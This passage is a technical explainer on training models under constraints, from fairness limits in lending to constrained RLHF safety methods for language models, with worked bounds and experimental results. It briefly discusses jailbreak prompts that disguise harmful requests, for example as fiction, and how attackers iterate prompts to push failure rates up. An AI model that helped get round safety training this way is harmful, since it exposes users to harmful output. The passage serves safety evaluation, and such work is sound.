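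Suppose the maximum loss is 1 and the model family is rich enough that we can ignore ν. The factor 1 + Δ can then reach 11 with a margin of 0.1, and 101 with a margin of 0.01. Because ζ shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the smaller margin requires about 84 times as many records for the same guarantee. The lender can't work out in advance how many records it needs without already knowing something about the distribution it is sampling to learn about. If it later retrains on applicants from T, the margin may have changed, and a sample that was large enough for S may be too small.

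Rahimi and colleagues also prove that, for the very rich family of models they study, no sample size is enough for every distribution, even without constraints. That result comes from the richness of the family, so it doesn't carry over to a network of fixed size, although the argument about margins does.

### Signs of failure

Multipliers sometimes oscillate only because the step size is too large. In the worked example, each round multiplies the distance between λ and 1 by 1 − η/2. A step size of 4 makes this factor −1, so λ alternates between 0 and 2 forever and θ alternates between 1 and 0. With a smaller step size, λ converges to 1. In the cosine example no step size helps, because no multiplier gives π/6 as the solution.

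A large swing in the multiplier does not always mean that training has failed. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier while limiting its loss on adversarially altered images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. They suggest that the constraint first steered the model towards a good region, where the model needed little further pressure.

When multipliers oscillate, the last model may violate the limit even though the average over all rounds satisfies it. With a step size of 4, the developer gets θ = 1 or θ = 0 depending on when training stops, but the average is 0.5, the correct answer. Averaging parameters works here because the problem is convex. It fails in the cosine example, where the average of the two ends is π/4 and sin x is about 0.71, above the limit of 0.5. When averaging fails, a random draw from the saved models is the safe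 choice. Chamon and colleagues prove that its expected violation is at most the sampling error plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. They have no such guarantee for the last model, although their experiments suggest that it is usually acceptable. Developers who need a single model can combine the saved models by voting or weighted averaging, as Cotter and colleagues suggest, but the guarantee doesn't cover the combined model.

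If no model can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing. Suppose θ in the worked example can't go below 0.6. After a few rounds it stays at 0.6, the violation stays at 0.1, and λ rises by 0.1 every round. With a cap such as Agarwal and colleagues' B, the multiplier stops near the cap, but the violation remains. The cause may be two fairness definitions that contradict each other, in which case Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees become empty. It may also be chance in a small sample, since a limit that is feasible on the distribution can be infeasible on the sampled records. Relaxing the limit slightly restores a solution. Cotter and colleagues use bisection to find the smallest violation that some mixture of their saved models can achieve, and relax the limit by that amount.

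## Testing the constraint on held-out data

When training succeeds, the lender's model meets the limit on the training sample, but it often exceeds the limit on new applicants from the same distribution S. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) say that developers should expect slight violations on new data.

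### Why a constraint met in training fails on new data

Part of the cause is selection. Suppose the lender compares 20 models that all have a true gap in approval rates of 0.06, just over its limit of 0.05. Sampling error in each measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so each model has a 16% chance of measuring 0.05 or less. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 appears to meet the limit. The lender picks that one, but its true gap is still 0.06, and it would pass on a new sample only 16% of the time. Training a neural network searches through far more than 20 models, so it has many more chances to find one that only appears to comply, which is overfitting applied to V instead of the loss.

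The other cause is that training usually pushes a model up to its limit. This explains the result of Xue and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that such a model exceeds the limit on the underlying distribution about half the time. They show that, for large samples and a fixed number of parameters, the true V approximately follows a normal distribution centred on the limit with standard deviation σ/√n, where n is the number of records and σ is the standard deviation of the constraint function across records. Half of this distribution lies above the limit, however large n is.

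More data makes violations smaller but not less frequent. If V is a rate near 5%, σ is about 0.22, so the true V has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 records and 0.05 percentage points with 200,000. A lender that can accept 5.05% needs only a larger sample, but one with a strict legal limit of 5% still has a one-in-two chance of exceeding it.

The result applies only when the constraint is binding, meaning the best unconstrained model would violate it. It also assumes that losses are smooth and that there is a single best solution, which neural networks rarely have. With several binding constraints, the chance of meeting them all falls quickly, to one in 32 for five independent constraints.

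### A margin from a ball of distributions

The obvious remedy is to train to a tighter limit, but the lender has to decide how much tighter. One option is a margin large enough for every model in the family at once. Xue and colleagues consider this wasteful, because a model whose V varies little between records needs less of a margin than one whose V varies a lot. A second option is to base the margin on each model's own standard error:

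measured V + z · σ̂(θ)/√n ≤ ε

Here σ̂(θ) is the sample standard deviation, and z is 1.645 for a 95% chance of meeting the true limit. This probability is accurate for large samples, but the new constraint is generally not convex even if the original was, so standard training methods work poorly on it.

Xue and colleagues' own method produces nearly the same margin in a form that suits dual ascent. It considers what V would be if some records counted for more than others. Each set of weights w₁, …, w_n is a distribution over the sampled records, and its distance from the original equal weights is the chi-square divergence:

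(1/n) · [(n·w₁ − 1)² + … + (n·w_n − 1)²]

V must stay under the limit for every distribution within a distance of z²/n of the sample.

Suppose a reviewer judges 4% of a model's decisions on 2,000 records unacceptable, and the limit is 5%. The worst distribution in the ball gives those 80 records about 1.18 times their original weight and the rest slightly less, which raises V to 4.7%, so the model passes. A model with a measured rate of 4.5% would fail, because its worst case is 5.3%. The ball shrinks as the sample grows, so it allows only for sampling error. Covering distribution shift would require a radius that does not shrink.

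The test used census records and a logistic regression that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraint capped the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, with limits from 0.01 to 0.05. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary method met the limit on test data about half the time. The new method's success rates matched the requested rates of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. At the 95% setting, the error rate was about 2% higher than with the ordinary method. Logistic regression fits the theory's assumptions much better than a neural network does, so the match may be less exact for larger models.

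### Separate data for parameters and multipliers

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues address the selection problem by splitting the training records in half. The step that chooses θ uses the first half, and the step that updates the multipliers measures V on the second. The second half is much harder to overfit because it influences training only through the multipliers, roughly one number per constraint, whereas a network may have millions of parameters that can overfit the first half.

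For an idealised version of the algorithm, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the true V is within

B · √[(m · ln(10B′/κ) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)]

of its value on the second half. Here m is the number of constraints, n is the number of records in the second half, κ is the accuracy of the optimisation, and B and B′ are bounds on the range and size of the losses. The number of parameters does not appear. With B = B′ = 1, κ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 records, the bound is about 0.05 for one constraint and 0.12 for eight. That is too loose for a limit of 0.05, so the case for the method in practice depends on experiments.

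The experiments used four datasets and averaged results over 100 random splits. The comparison method used all the training records for both steps. In the table, "excess" is how many percentage points the model went over its most-violated limit on test data. A negative excess means the model stayed below every limit.

| Dataset | Excess, same data | Excess, separate data | Error, same data | Error, separate data |
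|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business listings | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

The COMPAS result shows constraint overfitting. Without a constraint, the network exceeded the limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 points on the test data. A constraint measured on the training data therefore had almost nothing to correct, and it reduced the test excess only to 3.8 points. Measuring the constraint on separate records reduced the test excess to 0.4 points.

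The method did not help with the business listings, where the models exceeded their limits even on the data used to enforce them. On the other three datasets it increased the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 points, probably in part because the θ step had only half the records. For Adult and COMPAS, Cotter and colleagues deliberately used oversized networks that would overfit, so the benefit may be smaller for a model that suits its data. Xue and colleagues add that splitting the data this way does not let the developer set the probability of a violation precisely.

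The second half cannot serve as the final test either, because it has influenced the model. The lender needs held-out data for that test, meaning records from S that play no part in training.

### An algorithm that can return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), build the final test into the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, if the model θ that it returns satisfies

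Pr(V(θ, S) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of failure. The probability refers to the random sample. If many lenders each drew their own records from S and ran the algorithm, at most a fraction δ of them should end up with a model that breaks the limit. Their basic version works as follows:

1. Put 20% of the records in one set and 80% in another.
2. Using the first set, find the model with the lowest loss among those that seem likely to pass the test in step 3. This model is the candidate.
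3. Using the second set, calculate an upper bound on the candidate's V that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at most ε, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

A candidate that barely meets the limit in step 2 will probably fail the test, so the algorithm predicts the margin that step 3 will add. One version doubles this prediction to be safe.

If the algorithm returns no solution, the lender can keep its existing procedure. This works less well where there is no acceptable fallback. An algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the definition, so a useful one must return models reasonably often.

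Even when the guarantee holds, a returned model may have less than a 95% chance of meeting its limit. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, up to 5% of them could still pass the test by luck, and every model the algorithm returned would violate it. Retrying weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs the probability of having returned a bad model can be as high as kδ, which is 50% for ten runs at δ = 0.05.

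Thomas and colleagues first tried the scheme on invented job applicants, limiting the difference between two groups' average prediction errors to 0.1, with δ = 0.05. One version calculated its bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It never returned a model that broke the limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. A version based on Student's t-test needed only about 10,000 and still returned a model that broke the limit less than 5% of the time. The t-test uses the spread in the data and assumes that averages are normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call such versions "quasi-Seldonian".

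The next experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The t-test versions were designed to keep the difference between the two average errors below 0.05 with about 95% probability. This is a strict limit because grades are on a 4.0 scale, as UMass notes in its account of the experiment. The t-test versions removed most of the bias.

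In a related task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, they compared five definitions of fairness over 250 trials. Their algorithms reliably enforced all five. Fairlearn, which implements Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach, and Zafar and colleagues' method each produced unfair models under at least one definition. Neither method was designed to limit the probability of failure, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of adding a final test.

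The last experiment adjusted insulin doses in a computer simulation of type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new dosing policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle and do not recommend either algorithm for clinical use.

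### How large the margin has to be

Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent measurements within a known range. Suppose a reviewer marks each of n test decisions 1 if it is unacceptable and 0 otherwise, and let V̂ be the average. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(θ, S) ≤ V̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. With 2,000 test cases the margin is √(3.0/4,000), or 0.027. To show that the true rate is at most 0.05, the lender needs a measured rate of at most about 0.023, or no more than 45 unacceptable decisions. With 500 cases the margin is 0.055, so the model fails even if the reviewer finds no unacceptable decisions. The lender needs at least 600 cases for a model with no unacceptable decisions to pass.

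Hoeffding's inequality is demanding because it allows for measurements that vary as much as possible, whereas a rare event varies little. An exact binomial test calculates how likely a result would be if the true rate were 5%. The test allows up to 16 unacceptable decisions in 500 cases and up to 83 in 2,000. If the reviewer finds none in 500, the test puts the true rate below 0.6%. The binomial test works only for yes-or-no outcomes, and extremely rare events need other methods. Developers can use either test to check how often a language model gives harmful responses.

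Testing a limit on the gap between two groups takes more data than testing a limit on a single rate. Thomas and colleagues pair each member of one group with a member of the other and average the differences. For approval decisions, each difference lies between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of a single decision and so doubles the margin. The lender must also rule out too large a gap in either direction, so it uses δ/2 for each. With 1,000 applicants per group, the margin is 0.086. Even if the measured gap is zero, the lender needs about 2,950 applicants per group to show this way that the true gap is within 0.05.

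### Where the proof uses the distribution

The proof of the bound is short. Let v₁, …, v_n be the reviewer's marks, V̂ their average, and t the margin.

1. The expected value of each mark is V(θ, S), because each test case comes from S and the lender fixed θ before looking at it.
2. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality says that the probability of V(θ, S) − V̂ ≥ t is at most e^(−snt) times the expected value of exp(s · [(V(θ, S) − v₁) + … + (V(θ, S) − v_n)]).
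3. Because the cases are independent, that expected value is a product of n separate ones.
4. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), because each mark lies between 0 and 1. This is Hoeffding's lemma.
5. The probability is therefore at most e^(−snt + ns²/8). Choosing s = 4t makes this as small as possible, e^(−2nt²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin.

The assumption of identical distributions is used in step 1. The other steps also work for independent cases from different distributions, but the bound then applies to the average of their expected values. Step 1 equates that average with V(θ, S). To get a guarantee for deployment, the lender would have to replace V(θ, S) with V(θ, T) in that step. A test on data from S justifies this only if V(θ, S) = V(θ, T), which the lender normally gets by assuming S = T.

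Step 1 is also the reason the test data must be separate. If the lender had used the test cases to choose θ, the marks for those cases would tend to be too low, and their expected value would no longer be V(θ, S).

Thomas and colleagues make the assumption explicit by requiring the training data and the data used to define V to have the same distribution. They leave open whether inequalities that tolerate some shift could give similar guarantees when future data differ slightly.

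### What more test data can and cannot reduce

The true violation rate in deployment is the sum of three terms:

V(θ, T) = V̂ + [V(θ, S) − V̂] + [V(θ, T) − V(θ, S)]

The rate at which a model violates the constraint in deployment is the rate measured on held-out data, plus the sampling error in that measurement, plus the effect of distribution shift. Hoeffding's inequality and the binomial test bound only the sampling error.

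Suppose 1% of a model's decisions about salaried applicants are unacceptable, and 11% of its decisions about self-employed applicants. In S, 10% of applicants are self-employed, so the overall rate is 2%. In T, half of them are, and the rate is 6%. The third term is therefore 0.04. If the measured rate is exactly 2%, larger tests give these results:

| Test cases from S | Margin | Upper bound on V(θ, S) | True V(θ, T) |
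|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| 200,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.06 |

The model meets a 5% limit in every row but exceeds it in deployment. With more test cases, the upper bound approaches 0.02, the true rate in S, and so moves further from the rate in T. The third term can also be negative, for instance if fewer applicants in T are self-employed. To estimate or bound this term, the lender needs data from T or an assumption about how far T can differ from S.

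## Constraining a language model

A lender's model gives one of two answers, so the lender can measure V by counting them. A language model can write a different text every time, and its developer needs a way to score text that nobody has read. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. The developer trains a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model, π_ref.
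2. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model r, learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 2 points higher than another wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.
3. The developer trains the language model to write responses with high rewards while staying near the reference model.

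The language model should stay near the reference model because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that maximises it freely tends to write worse responses. The KL divergence measures this distance as the average of log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the language model's own responses y to prompts x.

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, and these conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Constrained RLHF separates them. It adds a cost model c, trained on comparisons of which response is more harmful, and solves

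maximise [average of r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ, π_ref), subject to [average of c(x, y)] ≤ ε

V is the average cost, the loss is the negative of the quantity being maximised, and β sets how strongly the objective keeps the new model close to the reference model.

### Three distributions

The average cost depends on three distributions. The first is the distribution of prompts, which the method assumes will be the same in deployment. The second is the distribution of the model's own responses, which changes whenever θ changes. The third, D̃ in Raab's notation, is the distribution of the comparisons used to train the cost model. As with any learned V, training the language model can move its behaviour outside what D̃ covers.

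A lender can score the same 10,000 applicants under any θ, because their records do not depend on θ. A language model's responses change with θ, so a developer can use 10,000 stored responses to measure V only for the model that wrote them. To find V for a new θ, the developer has to let the new model answer the prompts and then score its answers.

Reusing stored responses takes less work than generating and scoring new ones, and much of the recent work trains on them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does so without a reward model, using pairs of stored responses to raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. Suppose a model gives a safe and an unsafe stored response a combined probability of 1%. Training can make the safe one nine times as likely as the unsafe one, so the model appears to have learned the comparison. But the responses that make up the other 99% of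 the probability remain unscored.

### Safe RLHF

Most of this work builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues describe its design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). Annotators judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. Dual ascent then keeps the average cost at or below 0.

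This limit is meaningful only if a cost of 0 separates harmless responses from harmful ones. The Bradley–Terry formula does not set that boundary. It uses only the difference between costs, so costs of 3 and 1 predict the same choice as costs of 103 and 101. Safe RLHF therefore adds terms to the cost model's training loss that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down.

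Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Safe RLHF and had GPT-4 compare it with the starting model on 100 unseen prompts. GPT-4 rated the Safe RLHF model more helpful in 76% of cases and the starting model more helpful in 16%. For harmlessness, the figures were 77% and 6%. Beaver-v3, a model that Dai and colleagues trained, has also performed well. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) found that it outscored their own newer method on the test prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset. However, the scores came from Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models, which may have favoured it.

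Safe RLHF requires the developer to train three networks, and updating the multiplier and the language model together takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. The method also gives no probability that the finished model meets its limit.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the alternation by computing the multiplier first. For a given λ, the best model, among all possible ways of distributing probability over responses, has a known formula:

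π_λ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y))/β]

The developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model, score them once, and use the formula to calculate the λ that would meet the limit. One ordinary training run with that λ is then enough.

Suppose a risky prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model produces each with probability 0.5. One is harmful but more helpful (r = 1, c = 1), and the other is a safe refusal (r = 0, c = −1). With β = 1, the formula makes the harmful response e^(1 − 2λ) times as likely as the refusal. If the average cost must be at most −0.8, the harmful response can appear at most 10% of the time, which requires λ ≈ 1.6.

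Now suppose half of all prompts are ordinary, and every response to them has a cost of −1. The risky prompts can then have an average cost of −0.6, with harmful responses 20% of the time, and λ ≈ 1.2 is enough. If the developer trains with this multiplier and every prompt in deployment is risky, the average cost rises to −0.6, which exceeds the limit.

Huang and colleagues state the limit as a required improvement over the reference model on the same prompts. The choice of zero point then doesn't matter, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes both models' averages equally. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated a multiplier for each of eight required improvements, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each multiplier. The predicted improvements matched the measured ones well, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints.

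The method needs a large number of samples. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the multiplier was too high for strict limits, so a developer would give up more helpfulness than necessary. The method also depends on how accurate the scoring models are. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true safety is at most proportional to the safety model's error, but they measure that error on the reference model's responses. A model that has moved away from the reference may write responses that the safety model judges less accurately.

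### Repeating the calculation during training

The formula assumes a model that can represent any distribution over responses, which a real network can only approximate. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), therefore returns to alternating between training the model and adjusting the multiplier. The method starts from the one-shot multiplier. In each round, it trains the model for one pass over the data, samples 64 responses from the updated model to each of 600 prompts, and adjusts the multiplier according to their scores.

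When the required improvement ranged from 3 to 9 points, the one-shot method tended to fall short of small requirements and overshoot large ones. The iterative method stayed closer throughout and was more helpful at the same level of safety. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues required improvements in both harmlessness and humour. Their models generally met both requirements, but raising both from 0.2 to 1.0 eliminated the gain in helpfulness, which fell from 1.11 points to −0.02.

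Every round requires 38,400 new responses, although the total number of training passes was the same as for the one-shot method. The theory does not explain the iterative method's better results. Zhang and colleagues bound the constraint error of both methods by the square root of the network's approximation error, and the bound for the iterative method has an extra factor that can only loosen it. They leave robustness and tests on larger models to future work.

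### Training two networks instead of three

Du and colleagues reduce the memory needed for training. They first train a model for helpfulness with DPO, then use its probabilities in place of a reward model while training the final model on harm comparisons. This requires two trained networks instead of three, and the basic version's training fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor, unlike Beaver-v3's.

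Their guarantee is that both the loss of helpfulness and the violation of the limit approach zero with enough iterations, human feedback and preference data. It requires the comparisons to cover the trained model's responses, so the problem with stored answers recurs. A second algorithm removes this requirement by collecting new comparisons during training, but the bounds still grow with the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses, which makes them too large to be very informative for a real language model.

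The tested versions also differ from the one in the proof, which requires people to judge the current model's responses in every round. To avoid this expense, Du and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in one version, which turns the constraint back into a penalty with a guessed weight. Another version updates the multiplier using Safe RLHF's existing cost model. It performed much better than the fixed-multiplier version it started from, but it needs the third network again.

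### A penalty that applies only above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a different kind of fixed-weight penalty, λ · max(0, V − ε), which is zero while the model meets its limit. This penalty also works in Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, where an ordinary penalty fails. Minimising cos x + c · max(0, sin x − 0.5) gives the correct solution, π/6, for any c above about 1.73.

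The penalty weight still has to be large enough. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a weight of R/κ limits the excess over ε to κ. The penalised optimum scores at least as well as the best model that meets the limit, so its penalty cannot exceed the extra reward it gains over that model, which is at most R. With R = 1, a weight of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.01. This assumes that training finds the optimum, which nobody can check for a neural network. Pandit and colleagues chose their weight by trying several values.

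Pandit and colleagues also replace the cost model. When two harmless responses are compared, a Bradley–Terry model has to give one of them a higher cost. Comparisons also quickly outnumber labels, since five responses have five safety labels but ten possible pairs. They construct a five-response example in which a harmless response gets a cost on the harmful side of zero. They train their own cost model only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, using 2,500 examples. Its zero point is clear, but they label anything that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the actual user's purpose.

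### High-confidence RLHF

None of these methods tests the finished model on held-out prompts before accepting it. High-confidence RLHF (Chittepu et al., 2025) adds such a test. It uses the Seldonian scheme of Thomas et al., in which δ is the acceptable probability of returning a model that breaks its limit.

To select the candidate, the method maximises reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

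average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ ε, where K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the size of the test set, and t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2. The extra margin compensates for selection during training. Dual ascent enforces the limit.

The safety test scores the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts and calculates

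average cost + t · (standard deviation of cost)/√n

If this bound is at most ε, the method returns the candidate. The proof assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average cost, which is true only if the candidate generated the responses. Scoring responses that came with the dataset would give a valid bound for a different model.

The training margin is much larger than the test margin. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test responses and batches of, say, 64, K is about 0.69, while the test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. A candidate that meets the training limit should therefore pass the test easily.

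The experimental results are consistent with this. Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time with 1,000 resampled training examples and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would put the true failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Because no candidate failed, the experiment also does not show how well the test catches candidates that exceed the limit.

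A second experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one run for each:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| High-confidence RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

GPT-4 also rated the new method's responses better on 100 unseen prompts, by 55% to 30% for helpfulness and 46% to 29% for harmlessness. The gain in helpfulness is surprising because a stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward. The gain probably comes from differences in how well the training runs went.

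The guarantee has a weakness even when the data distribution does not shift. Chittepu and colleagues left out the loss terms that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point of its cost model. Their cost model learns only from comparisons, so nothing ensures that 0 separates harmless from harmful. With probability 1 − δ, the language model's average cost is below a threshold, but annotators never defined what that threshold means. Stating the limit as an improvement over the reference model, as Huang and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

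Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantees "assume a stationary prompt distribution between training and deployment." They say this assumption could fail if harmful prompts that were rare in training become more common, or if users rephrase their requests to avoid detection. They leave both problems to future work.

### When the mix of prompts changes

The first of these failures is simple to calculate. Suppose a model violates its policy on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of adversarial ones, which people write to get around its safety training. If a share a of all prompts is adversarial, the overall violation rate is

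0.001 · (1 − a) + 0.3 · a

| Adversarial share | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 16.4% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 15.1% |

A developer who tests at a 2% share finds the model far below a 5% limit. The same model exceeds the limit once the share passes about 16%, although it answers each kind of prompt exactly as before. A public tool could reach that share if its ordinary users left or a group of attackers arrived.

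Measuring the violation rate separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the risk before deployment, but a test at the original mix includes too few adversarial prompts to give more than a rough estimate for them. With 2,000 test prompts, about 40 are adversarial, and the model violates its policy on about 12 of those. The 95% confidence interval for the adversarial violation rate runs from roughly 17% to 47%, so the share of adversarial prompts at which the model breaks the limit could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. Testing 2,000 additional adversarial prompts would narrow this range considerably.

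Separate rates let the developer calculate V for any mix, provided the rates stay fixed. The adversarial rate may rise, however, because attackers can find more effective wording. If adversarial prompts make up 2% of the mix, a rise has little effect on the average, since the overall rate would be only 2.1% even if every adversarial prompt succeeded. If they make up 10%, the overall rate exceeds the limit once the adversarial rate rises from 30% to 49%.

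### Checking responses as the model writes them

A developer can also leave θ unchanged and apply the limit when the model answers, an approach called constrained decoding. In a simple version, the model writes several responses and the developer uses a cost model to pick an acceptable one. Pandit and colleagues report that ten candidates per prompt were enough in their tests.

Suppose the cost model rejects 90% of harmful responses and no harmless ones, and the system returns the first response that passes. On adversarial prompts, 70% of responses are harmless and all of them pass, while 3% are harmful and pass. The violation rate among returned responses falls from 30% to 0.03/0.73, or 4.1%, so the 5% limit holds for any mix of prompts. This requires extra computation on every request.

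The protection depends on the cost model working equally well on new prompts. If it catches only half the harmful responses to a new kind of request, the violation rate for that kind is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%, and the limit is exceeded once such requests make up about 28% of prompts. Constrained decoding tolerates a larger change in the mix of prompts, but it relies more heavily on D̃.

### Limits on the tail

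Because V is an average, 95 responses with a cost of −1 each can offset 5 with a cost of 19 each, and the model still meets a limit of 0. Adding more very safe responses would offset even worse ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a limit on the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the responses of the new model and the reference model by cost and compares them at each quantile q, such as the median or the 99th percentile. If Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, the ideal is for the new model to have a Q no higher than the reference model's at every q, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. RAD instead measures

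average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))

and requires this to be at least some value κ. Training uses a smooth approximation from optimal transport, a theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.

The measure counts only improvements, so meeting κ does not ensure dominance, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose nine-tenths of the reference model's responses have a cost of 0 and one-tenth have a cost of 10, and the new model changes these costs to −2 and 15. The measured improvement is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which satisfies κ = 1.5 even though the highest cost has risen from 10 to 15.

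Weighting the quantiles can correct this. If the developer puts all the weight on the worst tenth, the improvement in the example is zero and the model fails. These weights correspond to spectral risk measures, which average the quantile costs with more weight on the higher ones. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst 5% gives the average cost of those responses. A medical service could concentrate the weight on the worst responses, while a general assistant could weight the quantiles more equally.

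Limiting the average over the worst 5% of responses also gives some protection against changes in the prompt mix. That average is the highest possible if no response becomes more than 20 times as common. In the prompt-mix example, violations make up 0.7% of responses before the mix changes, and so 14% of the worst 5%. Raising the adversarial share from 2% to 20% makes adversarial prompts only ten times as common, and the resulting violation rate of 6.1% is below 14%. A developer who had required the 14% figure to be below 5% would have rejected the model. But this protection covers only responses that already occur in the sample, and the estimate is much less precise than an ordinary average because the worst 5% of 2,000 responses is only 100.

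### Prompts unlike the training set

Several of these papers test whether a limit also holds for unfamiliar prompts. Chittepu and colleagues train RAD on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels, and test it on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests. They report that RAD generalised better to HarmBench than Safe RLHF or the model before safety training, while its helpfulness remained competitive with Safe RLHF's. This suggests that reducing costs across the whole distribution provides some safety margin for unfamiliar requests, though the evidence comes from only one outside benchmark.

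Pandit and colleagues tested 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, for example by presenting it as fiction. Neither model had seen these prompts in training:

| Model | Safe responses | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 22 | 98 |
| Pandit and colleagues' method | 106 | 14 |

The size of the difference depends on who is judging. The cost model used to train the winning method also produced the scores. Its training data included jailbreak responses, so the test prompts were new to that method but of a familiar kind. The new method's advantage was still clear, but much smaller, when humans judged responses to a broader set of 1,172 prompts that included jailbreaks. They found the new method's response less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. Human reviewers also found 56 unsafe responses among 898 that the new cost model had classified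 as safe.

Safe RLHF's poor result may be partly due to its cost model reacting to words instead of meaning. Pandit and colleagues show that it penalises refusals containing words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". On XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that separates harmless requests with alarming words from harmful ones, its classifications differed widely from those of human reviewers, while the new cost model's were close to them. However, Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's own language model as safe. This is strange because the language model was trained to score well on that cost model, and the cut-off used in the comparison may not have suited the cost model.

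Safety training plausibly generalises. Many harmful requests differ in wording but share a purpose, and a model that has learned to recognise the purpose can refuse new requests. The results on HarmBench and XSTest fit this explanation, since neither benchmark supplied training data. Du and colleagues trained their models on the Safe RLHF data, yet these models also scored better than those from every other method they tried on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat falsehoods.

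The case against assuming a fixed data distribution starts with Safe RLHF's 98 failures. A model can improve greatly on its own test set and still fail on most prompts of another kind. Training on examples of that kind helps, but other kinds of prompts will still be unfamiliar to the model. Pandit and colleagues warn that their models may stop being safe as jailbreak prompts evolve.

The two positions differ mainly over which new prompts matter. The evidence that training carries over to moderately different requests is encouraging, but a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, so even an unfamiliar one measures performance under only one distribution shift. Attackers can try many prompts on the deployed model and keep the ones that work. A 12% failure rate on 120 prompts chosen in advance is weak evidence of the failure rate on prompts chosen this way, which could be close to 100%.

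## Checking which constraints survive which changes in the data

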